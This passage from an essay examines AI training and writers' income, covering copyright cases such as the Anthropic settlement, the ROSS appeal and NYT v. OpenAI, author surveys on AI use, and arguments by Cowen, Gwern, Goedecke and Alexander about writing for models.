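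The brief illustrates this with Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and didn't owe him a fee each time she published a book. The comparison shows well why learning from a text shouldn't in itself require payment, but it leaves out the scale that worried Chhabria, since Didion could write only a limited number of books.

The argument about similarity is stronger. Even Chhabria acknowledged that no court had ever decided a case on this broad form of dilution, which would extend copyright to protect writers from competitors who copy none of their wording. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Congress should decide whether new technology justifies such a change. AI can also help people write, so a rule that made models scarcer or more expensive could reduce how much new work people create.

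The brief adds that compulsory licences would favour the largest AI companies, which can afford them, and established media companies, which have the most text to sell. Known deals fit that pattern, but this is a better reason to design payments differently, for instance through the intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose, than to pay nobody.

### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. It settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the agreement in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each before costs. The lawyers receive $101.6 million, and administration and other expenses take about $21 million more. But the plan divides the rest among valid claims, and copyright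 owners had claimed only 91.3% of the books by April. If no more claims arrived, the payment would still be about $3,100 per claimed book, or about $1,560 for an author who split it equally with a publisher.

Anthropic's settlement was about piracy, so the amount per book is not a market price for AI training. Anthropic said that none of the pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The amount also reflects the risk of a trial, where the law would have allowed damages of at least $750 per book for ordinary infringement and far more for wilful infringement. Authors kept the right to sue over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company did from late August 2025 onward.

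The settlement excluded much niche writing. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier, as well as prompt registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. Several Italian publishers and others objected that the list of covered books left out theirs. The court replied that owners of unlisted books could still sue because they hadn't given up any claims. But a lawsuit over one obscure book could easily cost more than it won.

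A post on a personal website would not have qualified. Neither would an unregistered local history that its author had printed at a copy shop, even if it was the only source on its subject.

### The cases now before the courts

In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It upheld a ruling against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court opinions. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS had copied them to become a direct competitor (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). It stressed that the case was not about generative AI, so the ruling doesn't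 settle whether companies such as OpenAI can train on text for free.

The largest such case is in New York, where *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders by mid-November but had not yet ruled.

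OpenAI relies on the two California rulings and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers don't replace *Times* articles. The newspaper replies that the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). So the outcome may depend on evidence of such competition, which was missing in *Kadrey*. News may also be easier to replace than a novel, since a summary may satisfy a reader who wants to know what happened yesterday.

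The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, Rijo reports. Models handle rarely documented subjects much better when they can search, so a rule that made AI companies pay for reproducing pages in answers could help a specialist site more than a rule about training. It would help less when the model paraphrased the information.

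Reference publishers are making a similar complaint. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it had copied nearly 100,000 articles for training. They say ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their text almost word for word and diverts readers whose visits and subscriptions pay for the work, according to The Washington Times (2026). They had sued the AI search company Perplexity on nearly identical grounds six months earlier (The Next Web, *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI*, 2026). An encyclopedia has a particular difficulty in court because its readers come largely for facts, which copyright does not protect.

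Smaller publishers may have another legal option. The independent news site Raw Story (2026) reported that on December 4, 2026, an appeals court in New York revived its lawsuit against OpenAI, which a lower court had dismissed. Raw Story accuses OpenAI of removing copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles it used for training. This kind of claim doesn't generally require a publisher to have registered every article, which few small sites do. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

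### Why a useful text can earn almost nothing

Copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. The US Supreme Court made this clear in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural*, a case about a company that had copied listings from a telephone directory. The court held that the work of collecting the listings wasn't enough to make them anyone's property.

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, which can seem backwards. Thomson Reuters could protect short summaries of public court opinions because its editors had chosen the words. Vigen spent months finding out why a footbridge existed, yet a news outlet or a model may freely repeat the answer in its own words. Without this rule, the first person to find a fact could own it, and later historians would need permission to mention it or build on it.

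Models depend on human writing as a whole, but this gives an individual writer little bargaining power. Suppose an AI company set aside $1 billion for writers and divided it equally over 10 trillion tokens of training text. Vigen would receive about 80 cents for his post of roughly 8,000 tokens. The company could also leave out his post, or almost any other single post, without users noticing.

Dividing payment equally undervalues pages on thinly covered subjects. To pay more for them, though, a company would have to identify them and estimate how often people would need them. It is much easier to buy a large archive at a flat price, or to use for free what the law allows.

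Writers could try to sell a discovery before publishing it, but they would face a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Hourly pay avoids this problem because an AI company can judge a cardiologist's qualifications without knowing what the cardiologist will write. Vigen had no qualifications in footbridges, and he had no answer to sell until he found the 1955 newspaper report.

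## Why writers say they go on writing

Vigen spent months looking for an answer that he had no way to sell. Many other people write for little or no money, and many who make a living from writing expect to earn less. Their explanations are good evidence of what motivates them, but not evidence of what readers will buy.

### How writers use and regard AI

NBER's summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's ebook study reports that nearly half of authors now use AI. BookBub's *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, similarly found that 45% used generative AI, 48% did not and had no plans to, and 7% might start. Among those who didn't use it, 84% considered it unethical, most often because companies had trained models on copyrighted work without paying. Among those who did, 74% (about a third of all respondents) didn't tell their readers, though the most common use was research.

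Only 16% of BookBub's authors wrote nonfiction. For *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 1,190 professional writers and editors, mostly of nonfiction. Of these, 61% used AI at least sometimes, but only 7% of the users ever published its text without significant editing. Among the heaviest users, 57% called AI good for the profession, compared with 3% of non-users. Yet 22% of the heaviest users had considered giving up their careers because of AI, about the same as the 24% of non-users.

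The heaviest users also had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for non-users. Content marketers were about four times as likely as journalists to be heavy users, so the gap may partly reflect pay differences between kinds of writing, and it doesn't show that AI raised anyone's pay.

Copywriters' use of AI has grown along with their opposition to it. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) found that 74% of 573 copywriters used AI, up from 59% two years earlier. But 64% said they would press a button to erase generative AI from the world, up from 45% in 2025. So at least 38% both use AI and would erase it. Some have little choice, since 35% said that a client, colleague or employer obliged them to use it.

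Reports of lost income vary widely. In Bernoff's survey, 40% of freelancers and small-agency workers said AI had reduced their income, as did 39% of the 258 novelists in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives a figure of 86% for authors, from a report by the Society of Authors and other groups campaigning for regulation.

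In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Friedman (2026) argues that the panic online hardly reflects what is happening at literary agencies and publishers. She and the novelists could both be right, because most authors need other income, such as copywriting or translation, and the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett says this work is drying up.

*Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports the views of more than 850 academic book authors, who may be the writers most like niche specialists. Most did not oppose generative AI itself, but many worried about companies training it on their books without a licence.

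### Writing for machine readers

Other writers want models to learn from their work. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (January 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen advised people to treat AI as part of their audience. He was already using language models at least ten times as much as Google, and expected many others to do the same. Someone whose article changes a model's answers about a subject could therefore influence far more people than would ever read the article. Cowen also suggested being nice to AI in case it returns the favour, though he admitted that this was conjecture.

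The software blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, accepts the first argument but not the second. He points out that a model doesn't consciously choose what to take from its training data, so flattering it should work no better than being nice to Google. He would instead write more and keep it free to read. He cites the success of "glue work", a term for the unrewarded coordination that holds teams together. Tanya Reilly popularised the term in a talk, and GPT-5 used it as soon as somebody asked about such work.

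In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who don't write are erasing their values and preferences from future models. Early text might matter most, because later models may learn largely from material that earlier ones produced. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay in The American Scholar, Dan Kagan-Kans quotes Gwern as saying that writers are "voting on the future of the shoggoth", a fictional monster whose name has become a nickname for inscrutable AI. Kagan-Kans points out that this influence might either compound as models improve or fade as they come to rely less on human ideas.

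Cowen and Gwern also hope that models will preserve something of a writer's mind after death. The blogger Scott Alexander finds the idea creepy. In *Writing For The AIs*, published on his site Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, he says he hates AI imitations of his style because they capture the quirks he likes least. He is pleased when ChatGPT refers someone to one of his posts, but thinks this usefulness has "a time limit", because models will soon review the evidence on a topic as well as he can.

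Alexander also doubts that essays will change models' conclusions. If a model averages its training data, one essay on atheism will hardly count against millennia of writing about religion. A model that instead reasons its way to an answer can do so without his essay if it is intelligent enough.

### Whether this works for niche subjects

Alexander's objection is weaker for Vigen's post on the history of a footbridge. Few other documents cover the subject, and a model seems to learn far more from an extra page when few others exist. A model also couldn't work out a former pupil's memories through more reasoning. So the case for writing for models is stronger for new facts about obscure subjects than for opinions on famous ones.

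However, a niche writer has fewer people to repeat their ideas. Goedecke notes that models are trained on much more discussion of popular posts than on the posts themselves. "Glue work" spread because many engineers repeated it. A page with 40 readers may not be repeated at all, and filters may remove it before training without the writer finding out. It has a better chance of being found through search, provided it is still online and open to crawlers.

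A language model may repeat a writer's facts without naming the writer. This doesn't bother Goedecke, who lets anyone republish his work. But in a survey of 13,574 British authors, 87% wanted credit if AI companies trained on their work, and even more wanted to be asked for permission and to be paid, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*.

A mistake can spread as easily as a fact. If the only account of a footbridge contains an honest error, AI answers could repeat it, just as they repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot dog contest. A specialist writing for models therefore has more reason than most to name the documents behind each claim and to say which parts are guesses, even if the warnings don't affect some models' answers.

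The advice also suits some livelihoods better than others. Goedecke calls writing for AI "counterproductive" for people who write for money, because a paywall keeps text out of training data and a free page gives readers less reason to pay. Cowen is a professor, and Goedecke says he doesn't blog for money. The pseudonymous Gwern Branwen publishes free essays, but human admirers help to support him on a scale few niche writers could count on. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, his notes on a 2024 interview with the podcaster, he reports that an appeal for donations at the end helped bring in a six-figure sum over the next few years.

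### Writing as a way of thinking

Some writers benefit mainly from the thinking they do while writing, before anyone reads the text. On the Asimov blog, Niko McCarty quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who borrows a line from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." McCarty adds that a vague or repetitive essay usually means its writer hasn't fully understood the argument.

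Rodriguez (2025), in *What will creative writers do once AI slop stops being slop?*, treats having ideas and putting them into words as separate processes, and thinks AI already dominates the second. Lamport's line suggests that they are hard to separate. Someone might believe that a thrift store had asked for Vigen's footbridge until they tried to explain the theory in writing, put the dates in order, and noticed that the plans came first. If they instead gave a model the theory and asked for a polished paragraph, they might miss the problem, though a good model might point it out.

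Writers can also think with a model's help. Just over half of the AI users in Bernoff's survey used it to find flaws in their writing. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Gwern describes how an image of coal and sunlight in a model's bad poem sent his own poem in a new direction. He thinks the bottleneck in writing is increasingly having a good idea, since a model can turn two original sentences into a decent essay.

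The larger limitation is that writing to think doesn't require an audience. A private notebook can clarify a person's thoughts just as well as a published essay. Writers who wrote only to think would still benefit, but readers and models would learn nothing from them.

### Reputation and readers

A published writer can build a reputation and answer for mistakes. In *You Don't Have to Use AI*, DiStasio advises freelancers to specialise, interview people and develop a distinctive voice. Her example of the healthcare writer Lisa Fields shows both the appeal and the weakness of this advice. Fields lost a client's "fairly dry, formulaic" articles to AI. The client later returned because the AI wasn't completely reliable and a person had to be accountable for the work, but it wanted her as an editor rather than a writer.

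A human byline doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In the ProCopywriters survey, 13% of respondents said someone had asked them for misleading or unethical copy in the past year, and nearly a quarter of this group produced it. Still, a writer who refuses can protect readers, and one with a reputation to lose has more reason to refuse. This is a reason to have a person responsible for a text, whether or not that person wrote every sentence.

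Many novelists say they write to connect with readers. One author in BookBub's survey wrote that AI would never connect with readers "the way I do". Rodriguez argues that readers experience a text, not its author's brain, so if a machine-written story moves them, its origin stops mattering. That claim is too strong, because the experiments with labels show that many people rate a story lower when they think AI wrote it. But those experiments found no clear fall in what readers would pay. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, who wants people to cherish human work, expects many readers to choose cheaper AI novels, much as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones.

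Rodriguez's argument also fits a novel better than a piece of research. Vigen's readers helped improve his account. A model could collect replies too, but people might be less willing to write to it.

### Recording what nobody has written down

McCarty thinks investigative reporters have quite good prospects, at least until robots get better at moving around the world. Cowen takes a similar view of books, according to Lines of Defence's *How Tyler Cowen uses AI 2025*, a set of notes on his talks. He suspects he may be writing his last book, and says models already answer most economics questions better than he does. But he expects books based on personal experience or interviews to stand out, and points out that people know secrets that AI doesn't.

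Gwern began his site partly because Wikipedia didn't allow original research. He has tested supplements on himself, and says that if work "isn't written up, then it never happened". At least five or six people told him they had started blinded experiments with small doses of LSD to prove him wrong, and he never heard from any of them again.

Gwern explains such losses with a model in which a project counts only if it passes every stage. Suppose there are five stages, such as having an idea, running the experiment, analysing it, writing it up and submitting it. Someone with a 50% chance of finishing each stage completes about 3% of projects, while someone with a 60% chance completes about 8%, so a small advantage at each stage more than doubles output. In Gwern's example, the second person publishes ten times as much, which would take about 13 stages at these odds.

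The same arithmetic shows how AI might help. If a model ensured that every project was written up and changed nothing else, the first person would complete twice as many projects. The extra reports could contain new facts even if a machine wrote every sentence, so the value of recording something new doesn't depend on a person writing the prose.

### A profession that may shrink

Several people who defend writing expect fewer people to make a living from it. McCarty describes writing as a career "on a downhill trajectory". He says his main reason for publishing is ego, and worries that even good writers will get a smaller share of readers' attention. Graham predicts that people who write moderately well will disappear, leaving some who write well and many who can't write at all. Cowen warns in another column, quoted in *Practicing my handwriting in 1439*, that AI may severely limit the status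 and earnings of people who work with words.

Rodriguez goes furthest. He expects creative writing to survive as a human activity but thinks it could shrink "to the point of irrelevance" as a profession. He imagines a small market for work certified as human-made, like the one that might remain for paintings if robots could paint new masterpieces.

Writing has never depended entirely on good pay. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT could have made much difference, and people still wrote novels. But research takes money as well as time. Vigen could fly to Kansas City to look for a missing file because he had another job, while someone who needed to sell the story might have stopped at the obituaries.
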